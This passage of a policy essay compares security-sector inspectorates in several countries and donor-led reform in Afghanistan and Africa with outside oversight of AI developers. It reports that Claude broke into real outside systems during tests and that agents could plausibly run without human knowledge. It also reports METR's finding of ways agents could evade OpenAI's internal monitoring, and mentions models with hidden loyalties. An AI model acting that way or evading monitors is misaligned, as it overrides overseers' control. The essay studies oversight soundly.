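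This worked for a time. In 2006 Inspector-General Zolile Ngcakani reported that agents had unlawfully watched the businessman Saki Macozoma, and President Thabo Mbeki dismissed the head of domestic intelligence, Billy Masetlha. Masetlha was widely seen as close to Mbeki's rival, Jacob Zuma, so the finding also suited the president.

The office's weakness was its administrative dependence on the intelligence service. Its money and much of its support came through the service, whose head also granted the inspector's security clearance. In 2008 a review commission recommended making the office a separate organisation, but the government did not act. The inspector's post later stood empty for about two years under Zuma's presidency, until Setlhomamaru Dintwe took it up in 2017.

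In 2018 Dintwe was investigating Arthur Fraser, the director-general of the State Security Agency, over a secret network of agents that Fraser had run years earlier. Fraser withdrew Dintwe's security clearance, so Dintwe could no longer read classified files despite his legal right of access. Dintwe went to court, and within days the new president, Cyril Ramaphosa, moved Fraser to the prisons department. Dintwe got his clearance back.

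Ramaphosa then appointed a panel under Sydney Mufamadi, a former police minister, to review the whole agency. The panel published a censored report in March 2019. It found that the agency had served factions of the ruling party and Zuma personally, that a covert unit had worked against Zuma's opponents and tried to influence the press, and that large amounts of cash had not been properly accounted for. The panel blamed the 2009 merger of the domestic and foreign services, which Zuma had carried out by proclamation, and recommended separating them and making the Inspector-General independent. Ramaphosa signed a law to split the agency in March 2025.

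The panel uncovered far more in six months than the permanent inspector had in a decade. But President Ramaphosa, who appointed it, wanted the answers, and most of its findings discredited his predecessor. He might have been less eager for findings about the agency under his own leadership. A standing inspectorate is meant to work even when the president doesn't want the answers, and South Africa's could not do so while the agency it inspected controlled its budget and security clearance.

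### Who has inspected algorithms

Inspectors in several countries have examined the software that security agencies use, mostly with ordinary methods.

In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit tested nine algorithms in Dutch government, including a police system that predicts where crime will happen. Auditors checked each against a list of basic requirements, asking who was responsible for it, what data went in, whether anyone had tested it for bias, and who could log in. They could do this without understanding the mathematics in much depth. Six of the nine failed, including the police system, which the police had not checked for bias.

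The Dutch intelligence reviewer, the CTIVD, has direct access to the services' computer systems, the digital equivalent of an unannounced inspection. In a published review of tools that automatically search public and commercial sources for information about people, the CTIVD found that the tools could reach enormous collections of personal data, some of it leaked, and that the law's safeguards were written for much more limited searches.

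Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency may see anything a security agency holds except cabinet secrets. It reviewed how the border agency selects air passengers for closer checks, which the border agency does partly by comparing their data with set patterns. The review found that the border agency had not always kept records good enough to show that its selections were lawful or non-discriminatory. In early 2026, the review agency began a study of AI across Canada's security agencies.

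In Britain, judges in the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office approve the most intrusive warrants before the agencies can use them, and inspectors from the same office visit the agencies afterwards. A panel of scientists advises the office on technology. Unlike most inspectorates, the office can therefore refuse an agency's next request. In 2019 the commissioner, Adrian Fulford, found that MI5, the domestic security service, had stored intercepted data unlawfully, and made it show improvements before new warrants could go ahead. MI5 had reported the problem to the commissioner itself, years after its own staff first noticed it, and inspectors had been visiting throughout that time.

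That case is a warning for anyone who hopes to inspect AI, because inspectors usually see what the agency knows to show them, and a model may have faults that nobody knows about. Dutch, Canadian and British reviewers have examined records, legal authority and data, but a model could have a hidden loyalty that doesn't show up in any of these. None of these reviewers is known to have tested a language model for one.

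AI can make inspection easier. Forethought points out that AI systems create records automatically and often write out their reasoning, so other AI systems could read everything and send suspicious cases to an oversight body such as a court or a congressional committee. It also suggests giving the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, more capacity to examine AI in national security. An inspector who can read all of an agency's decisions no longer has to rely on a sample. But the inspector must control the AI that reads the records, because an agency that could adjust it could decide what counts as suspicious.

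### American inspectors since January 2025

The United States had more of these oversight bodies than most countries. The Pentagon's inspector general reviewed the contracts for the Maven drone-imagery programme in 2022. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a five-member body that examines counter-terrorism programmes, held a public forum on AI in 2024.

On 24 January 2025, four days after taking office, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, including the Pentagon's. The law required 30 days' notice to Congress with detailed reasons for each dismissal, and Trump gave neither. In September a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate anyone, partly because the president could give notice and dismiss them again.

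Trump also removed the privacy board's three Democratic members that January, which left it with one member and no quorum. Two of them sued and won, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold. In October 2025 the White House budget office withheld money from the council that supports inspectors general, and the website that hosts their reports went offline for a time.

The offices still exist, and their hundreds of auditors do honest work. But the law protected their heads mainly by requiring notice before dismissal, and once a president ignored that requirement without consequence, every later inspector had a reason to be careful about angering a president. Northern Ireland's single term would not have helped, because it protects against the hope of reappointment more than against dismissal. Feaver's calculation also applies to presidents, and in this case the penalty for breaking the rule,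 C, was close to zero.

### METR's reviews of developers

No government inspectorate has a general right to enter an American AI developer. The closest equivalent is METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. It has no legal powers, so its access depends on what each company agrees to.

METR's earlier work was small in scale. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with four companies, concluded that AI agents inside them plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company approved what METR could disclose. In March one METR researcher spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents. METR (2026) reported that the researcher found several, but none that severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on sabotage. METR's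 Hugging Face investigation was planned for two days on OpenAI's premises but took six, as OpenAI let the investigators return twice because the first data were not enough.

Three more reviews came out in the autumn. David Rein of METR and Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research, another safety group, tested how OpenAI watches the AI agents that work inside the company. They described it in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026). Two teams examined parts of Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One team covered misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The other covered AI that speeds up AI research (METR's *Review of the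 "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). The terms differed a good deal:

| Review | Access | What the company could hold back |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring, published 22 October | Three weeks, 21 July to 11 August, with code, monitor settings, internal documents and about a dozen interviews | The full 61-page report went only to OpenAI's researchers and security staff |
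| Anthropic on misalignment, 20 October | The internal version of the risk report and nothing else | Anthropic could veto or cut the review, and did neither |
| Anthropic on automated research, 5 November | The internal risk report and extensive other private data | Anthropic could cut private information, and METR could disclose that it had |

At OpenAI, Rein and Kaufman found several ways an agent could have avoided the monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error, when the exercise began. They estimated that about 75 to 94 per cent of the agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). Even with the source code and three weeks, the two specialists could not narrow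 that range.

The exercise covered the system as it stood on 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it. OpenAI has since told METR that it has fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards. METR has not checked this, whereas in Northern Ireland the Oversight Commissioner's evaluators would have returned to do so.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment was probably low, but mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They could correct the overly reassuring impression left by the public report without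 revealing those examples.

A company's veto can influence reviewers even if the company never uses it, because they may soften their language in advance. That is hard to rule out here, although the reviewers' wording doesn't suggest they held back much. They made small changes after Anthropic's comments and kept their conclusions.

The November reviewers had more information. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

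Preparing for an inspection can also reveal problems before the inspectors have read anything. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems, because a faulty set-up had connected it to the internet. In August, while assembling records for METR, staff noticed a batch that the search had missed, containing a fourth case (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

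### Inspectors with a desk in the building

In September Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators permanently inside AI laboratories (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). The following month Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access" (Anthropic, 2026, *An update on independent evaluators*). Six METR staff now have company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. METR will publish its conclusions, though Anthropic can require it to cut certain sensitive material (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*). Anthropic does not pay METR, which takes no donations from AI companies or their staff.

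Anthropic has compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because a bank can't ask its examiners to leave.

The consultancy Accenture is also evaluating Anthropic's models, and Anthropic pays it to do so. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. It would prefer pooled or government money, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Accounting has long faced the same worry about whether auditors can be independent of the companies that pay them. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned $25 million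 for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services to it, and the next year Enron collapsed under debts that its accounts had hidden.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. One, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months to check whether the models could work covertly against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. It can't publish anything based on what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it separately. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

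The last rule is a reasonable defence against gossip, but it would have been awkward for O'Loan, whose police witnesses would have needed the chief constable's confirmation. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). He also thought Goodfire, one of the four assessors, would be doing something much like contract work for OpenAI, since the main readers of its work will be OpenAI's own researchers.

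### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*), but officials were reportedly considering making the terms binding (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

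The Accord had no dates until early December, when the companies agreed on these, as listed by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

| By | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engaged an outside auditor, and said which technical controls it will build and when |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopted basic in-house rules for those controls and, if possible, had independent board members check whether it is keeping its promises |

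Companies have to hire an auditor by the end of the year, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing the audit. A company could comply by signing a contract on 30 December.

The administration's AI task force agreed the dates with the companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and one of the vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator in its dispute with Anthropic. So the officials who follow up on the auditors come partly from agencies that buy the models. They have good reasons to want the models to be reliable, but less reason to want an auditor who asks how their agencies use them.

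### Measured against the six needs

| Need | Northern Ireland's Ombudsman | South Africa's Inspector-General in 2018 | METR at developers | Auditors under the Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access without notice | Yes, by law | Yes, by law, until the agency withdrew the clearance | What the company agrees to; broad at Anthropic since October | No rule |
| Own staff | Yes | A small office that relied on the agency | Yes | Depends on the firm |
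| Secure funding | Public money, through a government department | Through the agency | Donations and grants, none from developers | Nothing beyond the company's contract |
| Protected tenure | One seven-year term | A legal term, but the clearance was revocable | None in law | No rule |
| Publication | Yes, within limits set by the courts | Mostly secret | Yes, with some cuts by the company | No rule |
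| Duty to answer | Police must supply documents and can face an order to start disciplinary proceedings | Weak in practice | None in law | A board committee may review compliance |

METR has better access and staff than might be expected. In October it had more access to Anthropic than Dintwe had to South Africa's intelligence services while he had no security clearance. It also has people who understand the models, the area where Congress and most regulators are weakest.

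METR has no power that would survive a dispute with a developer. Anthropic and OpenAI let it in during a year when both wanted to look responsible, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. The arrangement will be tested when METR is about to publish something that would delay a profitable model. A company that ended the arrangement then would break a promise, and newspapers would report it, but it would break no law. Other developers don't have to let anyone in. The Ombudsman, by contrast, investigates all of Northern Ireland's police, including the officers most opposed to scrutiny.

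A legislature could fix most of this with rules like those banks already work under. It could require every developer above a certain size to admit an approved evaluator, charge them all a levy to pay for it, and have a public body assign evaluators to developers. The levy would also deal with Anthropic's complaint about funding. Evaluators would still be hard to find, because people with the skills to inspect a frontier model can earn far more by building one. A government that appointed the evaluators could also appoint its friends. Northern Ireland addressed that risk by sharing control over appointments and budgets between bodies that did not trust each other.

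Secrecy is a difficulty because publishing the 61-page report on OpenAI in full would reveal weaknesses that others could exploit. At present, though, the company decides who reads the full version. A law could require that a copy go to a regulator or to a few cleared members of a parliamentary committee, who could ask six months later what had been done about each weakness.

The Accord could support a check of that kind sooner. By 31 December each company has to announce a plan and a timetable for its safety controls. It will be clear on publication whether the plans are specific enough to count what has been done. If they are, anyone could publish every few months how many of the planned controls a company had carried out, as Constantine and Hutchinson did for Patten's 175 recommendations. The evaluators would need enough access to confirm that each control was in place and working.

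## Local ownership and the failures of donor-driven reform

The British state paid for the reform of Northern Ireland's police and remained in place after the reform ended. Most countries that attempt SSR after a war instead depend on a donor, a foreign state or international body that pays for the reform and often designs it too. Donors eventually withdraw, and many of the institutions they leave behind soon stop working. Specialists usually blame a lack of local ownership.

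### What local ownership means

Donors accepted the principle of local ownership before they had worked out what it required of them. Laurie Nathan, who helped write South Africa's 1996 defence white paper, tried to spell this out in *Local Ownership of Security Sector Reform* (2007), a guide for the British government. The guide defines local ownership as reform that local people design, manage and carry out, with foreigners in a supporting role, so local approval of a foreign project isn't enough.

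Suppose a donor thinks a country needs a police complaints commission. If the donor's lawyers adapt a law from home and the minister signs it after a workshop, the reform has local support but not local ownership. It is locally owned if the country's own officials, lawyers and victims' groups write the law, while the donor pays for their research and answers questions. Nathan also wants ownership to be national rather than governmental, so that parliament and civil society design the reform together with ministers.

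The argument for local ownership is largely practical. Officials put little effort into a system that strangers designed, and the strangers have often misjudged what the country needs or can afford. Nathan's conclusion that SSR without local ownership is "bound to fail" is too strong. Bosnia's police improved even though foreigners designed and ran almost all of the vetting, with serious injustices. However, foreign officials with the power to impose laws stayed in Bosnia for decades, which few donors are willing to do.

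Donors ignore the principle of local ownership partly because of real weaknesses in the countries they help. After a war, the government may have little legitimacy and few people who can draft a defence policy. Nathan thinks donors' own habits matter at least as much. They believe Western models work everywhere, their budgets require detailed plans in advance, and they need quick results because their funding cycles are short. Donors worry mostly about the recipients' faults, although their own are easier for them to fix.

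*From Policy to Practice* (Bryden 2007) describes how outsiders usually start security sector reform programmes, pay for them and supply most of the expertise, often promoting Western models. The field's standard manual, the OECD's handbook, also came out of this arrangement. The panel of experts that reviewed it, which included Alan Bryden of DCAF, wanted the handbook to treat local ownership as a necessary condition of success and to make clear that its intended readers were donors.

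### How donor-led reform goes wrong

Donor-led programmes tend to fail in a few recurring ways, and several often happen at once:

- **Imported templates.** Advisers rebuild the institutions they know from home, whether or not the country has the money, staff or electricity to run them.
- **Training and equipment before accountability.** The United States spent about $25 billion on Iraq's army, which fled Mosul in June 2014 although it outnumbered the attackers by more than 30 to one. Kleinfeld and Allen (2019), in *Why Security Sector Governance Matters in Fragile States*, blame sectarian divisions, corruption and patronage, which the training did not address. The ratio itself may be too high, because Iraq's prime minister announced later that year that the army had 50,000 soldiers on its payroll who did not turn up.
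- **Parallel systems.** Contractors do a ministry's work for it, as when an American company recruited Liberia's army. The work gets done sooner, but the ministry doesn't learn how to do it.
- **Form without function.** A country acquires an inspectorate or an anti-corruption unit with offices, a logo and a legal mandate, but it can't touch anyone important. Development economists call this isomorphic mimicry, after harmless snakes that have evolved the colours of venomous ones.
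- **Early departure.** The donor leaves on a date that suits its own voters, before local people can run what it built.

### Afghanistan

All five happened in Afghanistan. Between 2002 and mid-2021 the US Congress appropriated about $144.7 billion for reconstruction, more than it spent on the Marshall Plan after adjusting for inflation. Nearly $90 billion of this was for the army and police. In 2008 Congress created the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) to oversee the spending. SIGAR's *Final Report* (2025) identifies between $26 billion and $29.2 billion lost to waste, fraud and abuse.

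In 2002, foreign governments divided up the reform of Afghanistan's security sector, with the United States taking the army, Germany the police, Italy the courts, Britain counter-narcotics and Japan disarmament. In a chapter of Nathan's guide, written 14 years before the Afghan government collapsed, the British adviser Emma Sky listed what was going wrong. Security spending had reached 17 per cent of national income, far more than the state could ever pay for. The Afghan government controlled only 18 per cent of the aid. Donors trained soldiers but neglected the ministries and parliament that were supposed to direct them. They also relied on contractors and former officers who preferred to solve problems themselves.

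SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) describes an army that the United States built as a mirror image of its own. In the American-style supply system, units sent requests up the chain of command and depots supplied exactly what they had asked for. The system needed computers, good internet connections and literate clerks, all of which were scarce.

The helicopters are an even clearer example. Afghan mechanics already did most of the maintenance on the Soviet-designed Mi-17, and American advisers expected them to do all of it by 2019. But the United States began replacing the Mi-17s with American Black Hawks, partly because of its dispute with Russia over Crimea, and in 2020 foreign contractors did all the maintenance on those. The air force was the greatest advantage Afghan forces had over the Taliban, and the Pentagon did not expect it to be self-sufficient before 2030.

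### Soldiers on paper

In the summer of 2021 the Biden administration repeatedly said that Afghanistan had about 300,000 soldiers and police. Khalid Payenda, a former finance minister, later put the number available at 40,000 to 50,000. Some of the difference was "ghost soldiers", who existed only on the payroll so that commanders could pocket their wages. SIGAR estimated that about $300 million a year went to police whose existence nobody could verify.

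The United States spent $64.8 million on a payroll system meant to stop this. The system was supposed to check each record against a database of fingerprints and other biometric data, but nobody connected the two. SIGAR found 7,100 duplicate identity numbers. In spring 2019 the system showed fewer than 80,000 soldiers eligible for basic pay, while the defence ministry's records showed about 181,000.

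On 14 August 2021, the day before the Afghan government fell, the payroll listed 112,924 police, 93.5 per cent of them as present for duty. That was about 500 more police than on 29 July, when the Taliban had already taken roughly half the country's districts.

American officers had their own incentive to accept encouraging figures because their government wanted evidence that it could soon withdraw. In October 2010 they changed the label for the worst Afghan units from "ineffective" to "established". By August 2011 the highest rating was "independent with advisors", although the aim was a force that needed no advisers. The donor's own ratings were also a case of form without function.

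### Who owned the systems

The Americans often took control of a system because Afghan officials were stealing from it. Thieves took at least $154.4 million worth of fuel, for example, and the Pentagon responded by buying the fuel itself. That protected some of the money, but it also kept the Afghan ministries from learning to run the supply system honestly. A senior officer told SIGAR that Afghan commanders had to ask American advisers and contractors for data on their own forces.

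American-funded contractors also controlled the software that tracked weapons and spare parts, and former ministers and generals said that as a result they did not know what their own depots held. Contractors made up two-thirds of the advisers in the defence and interior ministries in July 2017. DynCorp, the company that had recruited Liberia's army, received more than $1 billion for its work in Afghanistan under contracts that set no measurable performance standards.

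Afghanistan's Major Crimes Task Force, set up to investigate corruption, started work in the interior ministry in 2009, with training from American federal agents. Within a year or so it had 200 investigators, 83 cases and nine convictions. In June 2010 it arrested Mohammad Zai Salehi, a senior official on the National Security Council. Salehi phoned President Hamid Karzai from his cell and was free within six hours. Karzai's government then began dismantling the task force, and in September President Obama told American agencies to stop investigating senior Afghan officials.

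SIGAR was probably the most effective inspectorate over the Afghan forces. Its investigations led to 171 criminal convictions, and no agency head could cancel its audits. But it reported to the American Congress, and the Afghan parliament had no comparable body.

### The collapse

In February 2020 the United States agreed with the Taliban to withdraw its troops and contractors. American airstrikes fell from 7,423 in 2019 to 1,631 in 2020. In May 2021 the United States began pulling out the contractors who maintained Afghan military aircraft. The Afghan army depended on those aircraft for supplies because the roads were too dangerous for quick deliveries, and units in the field ran short of ammunition, food and water. The Taliban took 33 of the 34 provinces in the ten days from 6 August.

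It is hard to say how much of this a better-designed reform would have prevented. The Pentagon and the State Department mostly refused to help with SIGAR's inquiry, so it relies on interviews with former Afghan officials and commanders, who had an incentive to blame Washington. The Pentagon disputed some of the conclusions. Afghan leaders also made serious mistakes. President Ashraf Ghani kept changing commanders and appointed loyalists, often because of their ethnicity, while well-trained younger officers lost influence.

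Several former American officials told SIGAR that success may never have been possible, whatever the strategy or funding. If they were right, local ownership could not have saved the project either, though it might have produced a cheaper army that Afghans knew how to supply. The Afghan special forces did best, because American trainers lived and fought alongside them without a deadline, but even they depended on American planning and air support.

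### Thirteen African countries

Afghanistan was unusually expensive and was at war throughout. Since the mid-1990s, thirteen African countries have attempted SSR after wars with a lot of foreign involvement: Burundi, the Central African Republic, Chad, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia, Libya, Mali, Sierra Leone, Somalia, South Sudan and Sudan. By 2016 Sierra Leone was the clearest success among them. The others failed or stalled at much the same points:

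| What went wrong | Examples |
|---|---|
| Nobody consulted the public, or nothing followed when they did | Some Liberian agencies did not know about the American-funded review of their own sector in 2006. Consultations in Mali and the Central African Republic led to so little that they embittered many participants. |
| DDR was late or short of money | Fighters in the Central African Republic gave up waiting for help and resumed attacks. In Mali, armed groups recruited people with the promise of a future payout. |
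| Armies merged only on paper | Chad, Côte d'Ivoire, Congo, Sudan and South Sudan kept separate chains of command. |
| Donors did not coordinate | In Somalia each country in the African Union force trained its own Somali units in its own way. Congo and Guinea-Bissau played donors off against each other. |
| Reformers left out important institutions | Liberia's programme initially ignored courts and prisons. Chad, Congo and the Central African Republic shielded their presidential guards. |

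Sierra Leone had more in common with two earlier successes, South Africa and Ethiopia, which reformed their forces before the term SSR was in use. All three governments had strong political reasons to change the forces they inherited, and most of the public agreed with them. They also found ways to learn what ordinary people wanted. Sierra Leone's new Office of National Security built a network of contacts in the countryside to learn about threats, then used it to ask people about their main worries. As a result, the government gave more attention to poverty and the police. Ethiopia's new rulers, who had relied on villagers' support as rebels, demobilised and resettled several hundred thousand fighters, although donors were reluctant to pay for parts of the plan.

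A technically poor programme can survive if the former enemies accept the peace. Liberia's disarmament, demobilisation and reintegration programme left out many fighters, but most Liberians accepted the settlement and UN peacekeepers stayed for years, so the war did not restart.

Three successes are too few to support firm conclusions. Governments that want reform may be more likely to consult people, so consultation may accompany success without causing it. There is also no agreed measure of success. South Africa's army later declined badly, and Ethiopia's government fought a war with the regional forces of Tigray from 2020 to 2022. In Sierra Leone, soldiers attacked a barracks and freed prisoners in November 2023, in what the government called an attempted coup. Still, donors often did better at providing money and equipment than at handling the politics, and equipment didn't make up for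 a government's unwillingness to reform.

### When the owner is a strongman

Charles Taylor insisted that Liberia's elected president had the right to rebuild its army. This was a demand for local ownership, and it ended with a private guard under Taylor's son.

Critics argue that "local" is too vague a word, because a president, a village elder and a gangster are all local. Nathan replies that these people have different responsibilities in a democracy, and that ownership has to extend to parliament and the public. In theory that excludes Charles Taylor, but in practice donors mostly deal with the central government, because it is easier and because they respect sovereignty. Training, vehicles and salaries then go through the president, who decides which units get them. In Chad, the presidential guard became stronger than the army. Donors who strengthen the central government in the name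 of local ownership may make a later strongman harder to remove.

Kleinfeld and Allen recommend that donors increase aid only as a government improves how it runs its forces, and that they include legislators and civil society in the agreement. But they doubt that aid can change the mind of a ruler who thinks corruption or repression is essential to staying in power.

Aid to Afghanistan also came with conditions. In 2015 its defence and interior ministries promised to meet 93 goals, but American officers rarely imposed penalties because they feared weakening an army in the middle of a war. A donor can't easily punish a recipient it needs, just as a government can't easily punish an AI supplier it depends on. One donor also can't do much alone, because if it insists on reform while others keep paying, the recipient turns to the others.

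### Developers as donors

Like a country recovering from war, the American government lacks expertise and is being offered outside help. It has enough money and lawyers, but it lacks people who understand frontier AI. Others are offering it staff, drafts and funding, and developers are offering the most.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a set of laws for frontier developers. How much each would achieve depends on what the state can do for itself:

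| Amodei's proposal | If the state depends on developers | What the state would need |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory risk assessments | Officials file reports that they can't check | Staff who can see what a report has left out |
| Outside testing | Developers choose and pay the testers | Its own testers, or the power to assign them |
| Evaluators inside the companies | Companies can ask them to leave | A legal right to stay |
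| Government power to block risky training | Officials learn of a risky training run from the company running it | Its own evidence about computing power and what models can do |
| A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next | The company decides what counts as "much stronger" | A definition, and access to internal records |

Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that a regulator ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control.

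Part of the worry behind that phrase is that rules keep out competitors. If complying costs $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion pays 0.25 per cent of it, while a challenger with $200 million pays 25 per cent. The proposals cover only frontier developers, so most start-ups would be exempt, but a company trying to reach the frontier would not. Rivals have good reason to read closely any rules that the industry's leaders propose. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had all backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown.

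A captured regulator may also be too soft, but that criticism fits this plan less well, because a company that wanted weak oversight would be unlikely to propose letting the government stop its training runs. Much depends on the last column of the table, though, because an official who knows only what Anthropic chooses to disclose is unlikely to block it. Sacks's alternative of leaving companies alone would not give that official any more information.

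AI developers disagree about regulation, so they are unlike a single donor with a single agenda. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards in American elections. Leading the Future, a rival that favours lighter rules, had raised about $125 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Voters may well hear from both groups, but developers' money funds much of the argument on each side.

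### The case that only developers know enough

The best argument for letting developers shape their own oversight concerns knowledge:

1. Good rules require a detailed understanding of how frontier models behave.
2. Only the developers have that understanding.
3. So developers should design the rules, and perhaps do much of the checking.

Rules written without technical knowledge can be useless or harmful, as critics of military AI regulation have warned, so any sensible lawmaker would consult developers when writing AI law.

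Outsiders can learn quickly if they have access. Two specialists needed three weeks to find several ways round OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. Much of the developers' advantage comes from their control of the models and records, and a law could change that. Their advantage is a reason to hear them as witnesses, but it doesn't show that they should do the checking.

Aviation shows the danger of a regulator depending too heavily on the companies it oversees. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the work of approving new aircraft, partly because it lacks enough engineers of its own. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing greatly increased the power of an automatic system that pushes the plane's nose down. Two Boeing pilots misled the FAA officials who were deciding what airline pilots needed to know about the system, as Boeing admitted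 in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors. The system contributed to crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. The officials had the legal power to require more training but relied on Boeing for the information that would show whether it was needed.

### Foundations and borrowed laws

Charitable foundations look more like traditional donors, because they pay for expertise that the state lacks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, pays specialists in AI and other technologies to work in congressional offices and federal agencies. Much of its money has come from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Critics object that this gives one funder's worries, particularly about catastrophic risks, extra attention in government. They also point out that the foundation's main backer, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic.

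Defenders argue that these specialists work for the office that takes them in, and that scientific societies have lent experts to Congress in a similar way since 1973. A legislator is better off with a borrowed expert than with none. But free staff make it easier for Congress never to replace its old Office of Technology Assessment. Like the contractors in Kabul, they can do good work for years without the institution learning to manage without them. The arrangement builds lasting expertise only if the offices later hire some of these people with public money.

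Other governments copy a foreign law, such as a European or Californian statute. This takes little work and may spare companies from following dozens of different rules, but it doesn't provide the staff needed to enforce the copied law. A duty to report serious incidents achieves little in a country where no official can understand the reports and the developer has no office.

A borrowed law can still work, as Kenya has shown. Kenya modelled its 2019 data protection act closely on European law and appointed a commissioner the next year. Worldcoin, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, gave people cryptocurrency for scans of their irises. In 2023 the commissioner's office told it to stop scanning. The scanning continued, and the government suspended it in August. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered the company to delete the data. Although the text of the law was largely foreign,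 Kenya paid the regulator and Kenyan campaigners brought the court case.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Donors usually reform institutions other than their own. The United States paid for checks on another country's army and mostly wanted them to work, if only so that it could leave. An AI developer that funds its own evaluators is more like the Afghan interior ministry, which housed the task force that investigated its officials. Honest findings can cost the developer money, so it has a stronger motive than most donors to prefer checks that look sound but don't work.

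Foundations fit the comparison better because nobody is proposing to put them under civilian control. Their weakness is narrower, in that they may choose the wrong priorities or lose interest.

Another difference is that Afghanistan could not pay for its army, while the American government can easily pay for its own AI inspectors. If Congress set up a public body with 200 specialists and spent $1 million a year on each to compete with industry salaries, the total would be $200 million a year, or about 0.02 per cent of a $1 trillion defence budget. If the government keeps relying on developers and foundations, the reason will be attitude rather than money. Poorer countries would have to share such a body with their neighbours.

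### If the sponsor withdrew

One test of any such arrangement is whether public capacity would survive the sponsor's withdrawal. If developers stopped paying their evaluators, took back their laptops and supplied only what the law requires, METR would lose its desks at Anthropic but keep its staff and funding, which don't come from developers. Apollo would lose its access to OpenAI, which will end anyway when its four months are over. Companies could also abandon their promises under the voluntary White House Accord. California would still receive summaries of risks from models in internal use, because state law requires them, but it would need its own specialists to tell whether a summary was misleading.

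One test of local ownership is how many of the people a foundation paid for would still be working in government a year later. Another is whether a country's own officials could handle a case under a borrowed law without calling the advisers who drafted it.

Afghan commanders first had to manage without their contractors during the Taliban's final offensive. A government could test whether it can oversee AI without a developer's help before that help is withdrawn. Once a year, public staff could assess a frontier model using only the access the law guarantees, with no other help from the developer, and compare their findings with the developer's own risk report. If they had missed a dangerous capability that the developer had found, the government would know which skills or legal powers it lacked. It could then buy the skills or legislate for the powers while the developer was still cooperating.

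## Why armed institutions accept reform, and how fast it can go

Even a locally designed reform needs the army's cooperation. Officers have the weapons, so a law that halves their numbers or opens their files has little effect until they decide to comply. Where they did comply, something other than the law had usually persuaded them that they would lose more by resisting.

### What persuades officers

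The political scientist William Zartman argues that warring parties negotiate when they reach a "mutually hurting stalemate", in which neither expects to win and both find the fighting too costly to continue. Defeat, foreign troops, money and the prospect of joining an alliance can also bring officers round. Most of these pressures fade:

| What persuaded them | Example | What happened later |
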